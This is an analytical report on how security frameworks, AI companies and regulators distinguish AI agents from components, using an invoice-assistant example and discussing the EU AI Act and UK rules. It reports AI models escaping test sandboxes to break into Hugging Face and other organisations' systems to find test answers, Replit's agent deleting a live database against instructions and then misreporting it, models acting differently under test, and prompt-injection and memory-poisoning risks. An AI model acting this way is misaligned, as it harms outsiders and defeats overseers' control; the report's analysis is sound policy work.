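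The agencies recommend separate identities, approval steps and detailed logs, along with several duties that depend on how an agent performs over time. An organisation should give an agent little access at first, extend its autonomy gradually, and withdraw that autonomy after failures. The agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and should never be able to change its own privileges. Testers should try it at several levels of autonomy and with different tools and models.

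The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider alternatives such as dropping a low-value process altogether. Version E, which pays invoices, would probably fail this test. The advice is hard to reconcile with the agencies' own observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Organisations in those fields need to know how to protect an agent that already does sensitive work, and most of the guidance is about that. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's agency returned to such protections in August, calling for sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment), oversight and tight access controls.

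The agencies warn that test results for agents can change with small differences in wording, and that tests only partly reproduce real conditions. They also say that analysing components one at a time is not enough, and recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for dangerous interactions between parts that may each work correctly. However, they do not specify how much planning or autonomy makes a system agentic, so each organisation has to decide when the guidance applies.

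### Australia's guidance on harnesses

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has also published guidance that focuses on the harness. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses* dates the first version to 13 July 2026. In that version, the directorate also counts checking outputs and coordinating several agents as part of a harness. It chose the word "harness" to emphasise that the engineered system, not the model alone, delivers the capability.

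One of its examples is MDASH, a Microsoft harness that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents. The agents run on several models, and they find possible weaknesses in software, debate them and try to prove that an attacker could exploit them. Microsoft reports that MDASH helped its researchers find flaws in Windows. The directorate adds that Microsoft's June 2026 security update contained a record 206 fixes, but does not say how many came from MDASH.

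The July document is about using AI to attack and defend computer networks, so it doesn't list ways an agent can fail. It recommends adopting AI security tools, verifying their findings and fixing the weaknesses before attackers find them. The directorate consulted Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI, each of which makes one of the harnesses the document describes. That may partly explain the directorate's enthusiasm for these tools, though it also warns that a harness that can find and patch a weakness can equally exploit it.

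Newer guidance applies the idea to organisations' own agents. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, the guidance explains how the harness influences security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges controls in the harness. This matches OWASP's advice to secure the system around the model.

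A framework that assesses the harness works well for telling version C from version E, which could run the same model and differ only in their tools and memory. It is less useful for F, which has almost no harness.

### NIST's general framework and its supplements

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and describes four activities: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) points out that organisations carry out these activities, so the framework assesses an organisation's process and not the behaviour of a particular system. The framework has no separate category for agents, and a company would go through the same four activities for version A as for version E.

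This lets users start without first settling what an agent is, but they get no reminder to check an agent's credentials. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, note that the framework lists no risks specific to identity. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risk areas, including false output, data privacy and information security, but none is specifically about agents.

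Others have since written supplements that do cover them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published an Agentic Profile that keeps NIST's four activities. As Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe it, the profile adds tiers of autonomy and covers the risks of tool use, the monitoring of agents while they run, and accountability when one agent delegates work to another. A company that already follows NIST's framework can therefore add these checks without adopting a second one.

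NIST's own work on agents is more specialised. Its cyber security centre began a project in 2026 on how software and AI agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. In August 2025, NIST proposed separate sets of security controls for different uses of AI, including generative AI assistants, single agents and systems of several agents. Separating single agents from systems of several is useful because the Agentic list's entries on forged messages and cascading failures barely apply to an agent that works alone, such as version E.

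### Frameworks with a separate agent category

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failures in agentic systems in April 2025. It sorts failures by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are new to agents or already known from other AI systems. For example, it lists one agent impersonating another as new, and prompt injection, excessive agency and false output as already known.

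The second division improves on OWASP's two lists because a team that has just added tools to an existing chatbot can see which failures it should already have dealt with and which it has never had to consider. It also shows that much of an agent's risk comes from problems that components have too.

Eticas, an auditing company, has a category for agents among the eight in its published taxonomy. It covers systems that plan autonomously, call outside tools, carry out chains of actions and interact with other agents or environments with less human involvement. But Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for Eticas, assign several of OWASP's agent risks, including memory poisoning and unsafe code execution, to a general security category. They also have a category, still unpublished, for people's overreliance on AI. A clerk's trust in a bad summary from version A would belong there whether or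 not A was an agent.

IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups risks mainly by stage, such as the model's input, its output and the processing in between, and adds agents as another category. The same problem can therefore fall into two categories. For example, a poisoned email is an input and can also start an attack on an agent.

Kurtz and Krawiecka base their taxonomy on identity. They describe four capabilities of agents: calling tools, carrying out several steps without checking back with a person, delegating to other agents, and reading from and writing to persistent storage. Their 37 risks concern the credentials that AI systems use. Kurtz and Krawiecka are especially concerned about sequences of permitted steps that together produce a result nobody approved, as in the attack on GitHub's MCP tools.

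Their approach also covers non-AI service accounts and automated workflows. That would help with version F, because its payment program has credentials even though its model has none. But it makes the category very broad. Kurtz and Krawiecka attribute losses of $5.4–10 billion in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to an ungoverned automated agent, though the cause was a faulty update to conventional security software. Better control of credentials is worthwhile for such software too, but the outage is not evidence about language models that choose their own steps.

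### Frameworks without a line

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Because ATLAS lists techniques, its users can look for the ones that would work against their product without classifying the product first. In October 2025, MITRE added several techniques aimed at agents, including planting false information in an agent's memory and using the agent's tools to send data out.

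The five-country guidance is inconsistent about ATLAS. In their advice on deployment, the agencies recommend it as an up-to-date taxonomy for agentic systems. Later they write that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 LLM list focus on language model vulnerabilities and may miss attacks unique to agents. By May 2026, MITRE's additions to ATLAS had already made the second description somewhat out of date. OWASP's Agentic list had also been out for five months by then, and the agencies include it among their further resources but don't mention it in their criticism.

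A catalogue of attacks such as ATLAS has a different weakness, since it leaves out failures that involve no attacker. No one attacked the assistant that removed a gym customer from a waiting list, so ATLAS would give that assistant's developers little help in preventing the removal.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the broadest of these frameworks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that its fourth version gathers more than 1,700 risks from 74 other frameworks. It sorts them by cause and by subject. The causal categories separate risks caused by people from those caused by AI, intended harm from unintended harm, and harm before deployment from harm after it. None of these categories depends on whether a system has tools or memory, so a false summary from version A and a mistaken payment by version E could receive the same labels. MIT's team did add one subdomain in 2025 for risks that arise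 when several agents interact.

Such a collection helps a team find risks it has forgotten. It is much less suitable as a checklist, partly because it is so large and partly because its sources describe risks at different levels and it keeps those differences. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and a lack of diversity among developers appear side by side, although the first and third are possible causes of the second.

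| Framework and design | What it assesses | What makes something an agent | Extra duties for agents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-country guidance (Australian Signals Directorate and partners); supplement | The deployed system | Open-ended goals, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and long-term plans | Own identity, gradual autonomy, human approval, detailed logs; low-risk tasks only | A threshold for autonomy or planning; systems like F |
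| Harness update of July 2026 (Australian Signals Directorate); no line | A model and its harness | No test; the harness supplies planning and tools | None; advice on using AI for cyber defence | Failures of an organisation's own agents |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework; no line | The organisation's process | No separate definition | None | Risks specific to agents, including identity |
| Cloud Security Alliance Agentic Profile; supplement | The organisation's process, applied to agents | Tiers of autonomy instead of a single threshold | Checks on tools, running behaviour and delegation | Systems that are not agentic, which it leaves to NIST's framework |
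| Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures; separate category | The agentic system | Autonomy and interaction with an environment, often with memory and other agents | Suggested defences, not obligations | Ordinary components |
| Eticas taxonomy (Galdon Clavell and colleagues); separate category | Measured behaviour of a system | Planning, tools, chains of actions and reduced human involvement | An additional category to audit | Copyright and patent questions |
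| Identity taxonomy (Kurtz and Krawiecka); separate category | Machine identities and their access | Tools, several steps, delegation and lasting storage | Control of credentials, access and delegation | Harm that does not involve access rights |
| MITRE ATLAS; no line | Attack techniques | No test needed | None | Failures without an attacker |
| MIT AI Risk Repository; no line | Individual risks | No test; one subdomain on interacting agents | None | Guidance on which risks apply to a given product |

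The definitions in the third column all emphasize autonomy, but only some mention memory. Under none of them are the consequences of an output enough to make a system an agent. Version F is therefore either a component or unclassified in almost all of these taxonomies.

### How much do existing frameworks say about agents?

Galdon Clavell and colleagues measured how well 18 frameworks cover the eight published categories of the Eticas taxonomy. Their auditors compared the texts by hand and recorded the best match they found for any risk within a category. For agentic AI, they found a close or exact match in five frameworks, a weaker match in two, and no match in the other eleven. For bias and fairness, they found close matches in twelve.

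The five close matches are OWASP's Agentic list, the Cloud Security Alliance's profile, IBM's atlas, AIUC-1 (a certification standard for agents), and AIR 2024 (an academic taxonomy). The two weaker matches are NIST's general framework and the EU AI Act. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that only frameworks from 2025 or later cover agents directly. They attribute this to agents becoming common within about eighteen months, while laws and standards take years to negotiate.

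Their own table complicates this conclusion because it marks AIR 2024 as a close match, yet in the text they omit it and count only four frameworks with direct coverage. AIR 2024 is also older than the other four. Its researchers drew 314 kinds of risk from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies, so at least some of the material on autonomous systems must have existed before agents became popular products.

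General frameworks give agentic AI little coverage. Four of the frameworks are technical standards on a single subject, such as transparency or data privacy, which explains some of the eleven blanks. Of the other fourteen, five have close matches for agentic AI, but three of those five were written specifically for agents. Environmental impact is covered even less than agentic AI, with close matches in only four frameworks.

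The matching also involves judgement. The table shows no match between agentic AI and the MIT repository, but another reviewer might have counted the repository's subdomain on interacting agents, which is close to what Eticas calls "multi-agent integrity". Eticas also sells audits and uses the gap to argue for its own taxonomy. The paper discloses this commercial interest.

A framework with no match can still apply to agents. A general requirement for human oversight applies to version E even if nobody wrote it with agents in mind. But the company loses detail, because a general rule may require oversight of payments without prompting anyone to ask whether the agent can approve its own payments or whether an old permission still works. Supplements are probably the quickest way to add that detail, since revising them doesn't require reopening a law or an international standard.

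### Do AI companies rate the model or the agent?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have separate frameworks for catastrophic risks, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. These frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. The companies apply the frameworks to their most advanced models, regardless of what customers later build with them.

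OpenAI defines "Critical", its highest level for cyber security, by what a model can do. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" because the preliminary test results were so strong.

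A model could do neither of these things without a harness, so OpenAI's threshold describes an agent's behaviour even though the rating applies to the model.

The other two companies took a similar approach in the 2025 editions of their frameworks. Anthropic's evaluators had to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, another word for a harness, and from further training. Google DeepMind aimed to equip models with scaffolding in its tests so that the results would reflect the systems people were likely to build. All three companies assessed the model and used the harness as a tool for testing it.

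This choice makes sense because a developer releases one model to many customers and cannot inspect every harness they will write. Anyone who steals the model can also write their own harness. Testing the model with strong tools gives an estimate of the worst that any of these people could do with it, which the developer needs to decide whether to release it.

### What the UK's cyber range tests measured

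The UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, to measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, starting from its first access to the network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which represented a small, weakly defended company.

Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range, has stronger security controls and no route that its designers deliberately left open. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth.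 Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Several conditions made the attacks easier. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with the released products. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Twelve successes also leave some uncertainty about reliability, since a model that fails one run in five would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed throughout, and the difference between the models is clear.

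Such a test only makes sense with a harness. If the institute had asked the models to describe an attack in a single answer, it would have learned whether they knew the techniques, but not whether they could notice that a step had failed, try something else and continue for five hours. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, also measures planning and recovery from failure separately from short, well-defined tasks. In its tests of complete attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

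The choice of harness can change how AI models rank. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes tests of AI models as attackers on a real network. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that Claude Mythos was the only one of 18 models to complete the attack, but that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen concludes that testing models in isolation understates the danger, and that the unit of risk is the model together with its harness, tools and autonomy.

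In the same report, Booz Allen urges the United States to spend more on AI for cyber operations, and it has a commercial interest in that spending. But its result agrees with the Australian Signals Directorate's point that a capable harness can make up for a weaker model. A high score proves that at least one harness can produce the dangerous behaviour. A low score is weaker evidence, because the testers' harness may have been poor.

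### What model ratings and deployment lists miss

A model's rating does not change with the product around it. If the company used GPT-6 Astra for version A of the invoice assistant, the model would have the same cyber rating as it does with full control of a computer, even though it could only summarise invoices for a clerk. Version F might use a small, old model far below any catastrophic threshold and could still pay a fraudster repeatedly. Ratings also cannot show whether the payment tool has a spending limit, who can write to the assistant's memory, or whether a tired clerk approves everything.

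Test results don't show whether the tests themselves are safe. A model being tested with working tools is a deployed agent with its own permissions. Booz Allen describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model found unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. The model's capability made this possible, but the testers' containment also had to fail.

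Lists for particular deployments have the opposite weakness, because they don't distinguish between agents that differ only in their model. Suppose a company runs a coding agent that can execute commands on an internal network, and replaces GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The tools, memory and permissions stay the same, so the same ten OWASP entries apply. Yet the old model never broke into Zero Energy, and the new one did so in every completed run. The new agent may therefore be able to exploit a weakness in the company's network that was too difficult for the old one. The five-country agencies partly address this by recommending tests across different models, and they warn that a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

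The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, divides responsibility for safeguards along similar lines. Model developers continue to work on resistance to prompt injection and memory poisoning, while the organisations that deploy agents isolate them, limit their privileges and watch for unusual behaviour. Companies that supply tools and harnesses form another group. The division is reasonable, since a developer cannot set a customer's spending limits and a customer cannot retrain the model. But it relies on the developer telling customers when a new model is much more capable than the last, and on customers then reviewing the permissions they gave the weaker one.

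## Do laws and regulators treat agents separately?

The European Union's AI Act, the most far-reaching law on AI, has no separate category for agents. According to Conventus Law, the Act never uses the word "agent", and the European Commission considered adding agents in a recent package of amendments but decided against it. British regulators also rely on existing law, while Singapore has a framework specifically for agents.

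### Where agents fall under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for AI systems, the products built with them. The European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says both sets apply to agents. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and it counts as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface.

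The two sets of rules often apply to different companies. For example, a software firm might build version E of the invoice assistant on an OpenAI model and sell it to a company that will use it to pay its invoices.

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; if it poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk |
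| The software firm | Provider of an AI system | Avoid prohibited practices, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and meet stricter requirements if the system is high-risk |
| The company that uses E | Deployer | Fewer duties, mainly for high-risk systems and for labelling some AI-generated content |

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission determines whether it poses such a risk. The Act therefore takes account of the features that make agents dangerous, but it uses them to classify the model, much as the AI companies' own frameworks do.

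One company can have two of these roles. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat an organisation that develops a system for its own use as both a provider and a deployer. The company in the example would have both roles if it wrote E's harness itself. Roles can also change. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that buys a general office agent and uses it for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, may take on a provider's duties.

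The Act's strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products and affects their safety, or if its provider intends it for a listed use in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Whether the system acts by itself does not decide the matter. A model that scores CVs for a recruiter is probably high-risk, because employment is one of the eight areas, even if the model has no tools and a person reads every score. Version E can send money to a criminal, but it is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not on the list. The bank's fraud score would probably escape as well, since the Act lists credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. (The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, so the first of them apply from December 2027.)

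The Commission's most specific guidance on agents concerns a lighter duty: since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* explains that an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and who it is acting for. A provider that cannot tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people must design it to disclose this whenever contact is reasonably likely.

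If version E gained an email tool and queried an invoice with the printing firm, it would have to tell the firm that it was an AI system writing for the company. A special rule makes sense here because the developer of a chatbot knows that it will talk to people, but the developer of an agent may not know whom it will contact.

### Do the existing rules fit agents?

The case against a separate category rests on the Act's definition of an AI system. Under that definition, an AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and produces outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Version E fits easily. Version F also fits, because its "approve" is a decision that moves money, although most security taxonomies miss it. The Commission's preliminary view is that the definitions are sufficient to cover agents.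 Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, took a similar position in April.

*Regulating AI Agents*, by Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt, accepts that most agents are AI systems under the Act but argues that the Act's duties fit earlier kinds of AI better. Lawmakers tacitly assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role.

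Rules built on those assumptions apply to a particular model or system and can miss risks that come from where an agent works. The paper gives the example of a vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run in its own offices. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better there. The same system then ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An assessment based only on its performance in Anthropic's offices would have been too optimistic. The losses were trivial, and one example cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that results can get worse without any change to the system.

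The second problem is that responsibility is spread across several firms. If version E pays a fraudster, the cause might be the model, the harness, a tool or the permissions the company granted, and a different firm may control each one. The Act relies on providers to pass information along this chain. But OpenAI may never see the software firm's harness, and the company using E cannot inspect how OpenAI trained the model. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen these gaps in each firm's knowledge, and that disclosure duties do not close them.

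Regulators also have limited capacity to monitor agents. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit in the Commission's AI Office that evaluates the most advanced models employs 36 people. The office and its outside evaluators have struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. A unit that small would have trouble checking components too, but agents are harder to check because they can change after the first check.

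The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the definition determines whether the Act applies to agents, while the criticism is about what the Act requires once it applies. The definition is too broad to help determine those requirements. "Varying levels of autonomy" includes very low levels, so the Act does not distinguish version A from version E unless one of them has a high-risk use.

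*AI Agents Under EU Law* takes a middle course by sorting agents into nine categories of deployment and mapping their concrete actions to the legal duties those actions trigger. This approach requires no new law and is based directly on what an agent does, which the high-risk list covers only indirectly. But each company still has to work out the consequences for its own product, and no mapping can settle when an agent's gradual changes amount to a substantial modification, a problem the paper identifies.

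### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

Two disclosures in July 2026 gave the Act its first serious test. According to Faegre Drinker, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, had left a sealed test environment and broken into the servers of the model host Hugging Face to look for the answers to a security test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without authorisation.

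OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing their replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

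The dispute is about whether the Act applied to these systems yet, not whether they were agents. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Under the definitions the FAQ reproduces, a model goes on the market when someone first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity.

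Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, argues that this puts the incidents outside the Act. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent was put into service (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026, relaying a Euronews report). This is the more natural reading of the definitions, since OpenAI did not supply a model to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense.

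The Commission has two replies. An official told Euronews that it would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in that market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It has also told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing the model on the market. That argument would have much wider effects, because it could bring tests under the Act even when nothing escapes.

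Release dates could also matter, because the exemption covers only the period before a model goes on the market. MLex describes OpenAI's two models as unreleased, while Faegre Drinker describes only one that way. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption for that model. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could dispute whether that includes a test that reached the real world by accident.

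Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify its interpretation soon. The Commission told MLex that it would assess incidents case by case, which he considers too uncertain. He also argues that the risk begins when the technology exists, not when a company releases it to the public.

The incidents strongly support the concern about monitoring. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The incidents give less support to a separate legal category for agents, since defining agents would have settled this dispute only if their duties also began before release.

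There is a good argument for starting those duties earlier for agents, because some of their risks arise before release. Release is a reasonable starting point for rules on components, since testing one by itself usually leads to nothing worse than a bad answer on the tester's screen. An agent under test already has working tools, so it can harm outsiders before anyone has bought it.

### The UK's use of existing duties

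The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its regulators apply the laws they already enforce. On 30 October 2026, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on "personal AI agents". The statement sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents, according to *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), an announcement from the DRCF, the forum through which the regulators cooperate. The announcement does not define "personal AI agents".

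Earlier in the year, the same regulators had defined agentic AI in a DRCF discussion paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, as systems that can assess goals, plan workflows and autonomously carry out actions that affect real-world environments. Version E fits that definition. Version C may or may not fit, because it plans its own lookups but changes nothing, and Version F does no planning. According to Ashurst, the paper also ranks systems on five levels of autonomy, from "tool" to a largely theoretical "autonomous actor".

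The uncertainty over C does little harm because the duties do not depend on the definition. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) will apply two existing sets of rules to banks' agents. The senior managers regime makes named executives answerable for the parts of a firm they run, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank and its executives must therefore answer for wrongly freezing a customer's account, whether an agent or a fixed rule made the decision.

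Other regulators take the same approach. *UK Regulator Warns AI Agents May Exploit Consumers, Not Protect Them* (2026) reports that the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, considers businesses liable whether a person or a machine makes a decision. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) draws practical demands from the discussion paper. Agents should keep auditable records and have access only to the data they need. Businesses should set clear thresholds for when an agent must defer to a person, and that person must do more than rubber-stamp a decision with legal consequences.

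These demands closely resemble the security agencies' advice on agents, but they rest on laws that regulators can already enforce. However, the duties vary by sector. The Consumer Duty would not cover a furniture maker running version E, because the company is not a financial firm and its suppliers are not retail customers. Data protection law would help only if the invoices contained personal data.

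Even in finance, agents put pressure on the existing rules. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, finds no reason to rush into new rules, although it notes that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Freshfields (2026) reports that the review expects growing strain on several regimes, including the senior managers regime and the regulatory perimeter, which determines which activities need FCA authorisation.

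Deciding which companies fall within the regulatory perimeter is harder. A bank clearly does, but a technology company whose agent moves a customer's savings between banks might not. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) therefore addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Its expectations will be harder to enforce against those providers and platforms, because the FCA has much stronger powers over the firms it authorises.

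### Singapore's framework and an American proposal

Singapore's framework gives each agent a supervising user or department, while the EU's AI Act assigns duties to companies as providers and deployers. Responsibility is therefore more specific under Singapore's framework, and an investigator can find out who was in charge of a particular agent. In this respect, the framework is closer than the Act to the British senior managers regime.

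The framework is voluntary, so a company unsure about version C can adopt the parts that make sense for it. Singapore can therefore give detailed advice on agents without first defining them perfectly. However, a careless company can ignore the advice, and someone harmed by an agent would still need to rely on another law to win compensation.

A draft American bill would go further. The AI AGENT Act, summarised by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), would cover agents that serve consumers. An agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would have to act in a "fiduciary-like manner", putting the user's interests first as a trustee does. The bill is also meant to help new companies compete with the largest technology firms.

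The proposal ties a strong duty to what an agent can access. This is a sensible way to protect users, but many victims of agents are outsiders. OpenAI's models were not acting for a consumer when they broke into Hugging Face, and version E harms a business when it pays a false invoice. A duty of loyalty to the user would give little protection in either case.

### What does a legal line need that a checklist does not?

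An unclear checklist makes little more than some extra reading for a careful team, but a company that guesses wrong about whether a legal duty applies may be fined. A legal line between components and agents therefore has to be clear enough that a company can tell which rules will apply to a system before building or buying it.

OWASP's three features would fail this test because they leave the status of versions C, D and F open. The EU's definition of an AI system does better because it includes nearly everything, and most companies can tell from the EU's list of high-risk uses whether the high-risk rules apply to them. But the research exemption shows how easily the law can fail to give notice in a case that lawmakers did not foresee. The Commission's guidelines can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the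 Act authoritatively.

A legal line also has to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. A checklist can recommend spending limits without specifying whether the software firm or its customer should set them. If version E pays a fraudster, a court needs to know who had that duty. The AI Act partly answers this by giving providers and deployers different obligations, but it mainly provides for supervision and fines. Whether the customer can recover its money from the software firm depends largely on their contract and national law.

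Finally, the line has to be hard to evade by relabelling. Teams have no reason to cheat on a checklist they use to protect themselves, but a company facing expensive duties may be tempted to call its agent an "assistant". The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems address this by taking into account the provider's advertising and technical documents as well as its terms of service. A provider therefore cannot avoid high-risk status by excluding a use in the contract while promoting it elsewhere.

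The draft also treats several AI systems as a single system if they work together towards a high-risk purpose, including agents that act through linked steps. A similar rule for agents would stop a company from evading its duties by moving E's payments into a second program. The rule would have to go further than the EU's version because the second program might contain no AI.

Many definitions of an agent depend on autonomy, so the easiest way for a company to avoid the category could be to add a clerk who approves every payment without reading it. Under the EU's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, Arthur Cox explains, human involvement does not change a system's classification, because a reviewer does not alter the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk. A law on agents could likewise classify a system by what it could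 do if the clerk approved everything, then require the company to show that the clerk's review works.

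## Do real deployments fall on one side of the line?

Some AI products are clearly components or agents. Many others change after a company buys them, because someone connects a tool or switches off an approval prompt. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show that a company can know which kind of system it has and still lose data or money for reasons that have little to do with its classification.

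### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an online programming service with an agent that builds software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using it to build an application. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin restored the data.

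The lost production database belonged to Lemkin's project, and it was Lemkin who accused the agent of lying. Sotiropoulos wrongly says that the database was Replit's own and that Replit's chief executive said the agent "hid it and lied about it". Whose database it was matters because the customer suffered the loss, while Replit had designed the harness and decided what the agent could reach.

Replit correctly called the product an agent, since it could write code, run commands and change live data. Two things still went wrong. Lemkin's ban on changes was only text in the model's input, with no code in the harness to enforce it. The agent also had access to the live database while it was still developing the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the service would separate development and live databases. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent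 could plan without changing anything.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the incident to illustrate ASI10, rogue agents, which they associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The label is understandable because the agent made a false report, but a model can also make a false statement about a database because it lacks information about the backups. Replit's remedies would have helped in either case. They removed access the agent didn't need, which is the standard remedy for excessive agency.

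Rules for agents would have required a control that was missing here. The five-country guidance calls for a person to approve the deletion of critical records. But it came out ten months after the incident, and OWASP's Agentic list five months after. Replit could already have found the right advice in the 2025 LLM list, which covers components. Its entry on excessive agency recommended an independent check on high-impact actions. Programmers had also been keeping development and live databases separate since long before language models.

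### The compromised release of Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install in their code editors. Also in July 2025, an outsider exploited a badly configured credential in Amazon's build system and added code to the assistant's public repository. Amazon shipped that code in an official release. The code was supposed to start the assistant with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a coding mistake prevented it from running. Amazon withdrew the release and reported that no customer had lost anything.

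Amazon marketed the product as an assistant, but earlier that year the company had added features that let it run commands and edit files by itself. By then the product was an agent under most definitions, including Willison's, because it could run tools in a loop towards a goal.

OWASP uses the incident as its example for ASI02, tool misuse. That entry describes what would have happened on a programmer's computer. The entry fits the cause less well, because the attacker didn't need to fool a model to get into the release. The weak points were the build credential and the review of changes, which belong under supply chain risks. Both OWASP lists have an entry on those risks, and security standards for software without AI cover them too.

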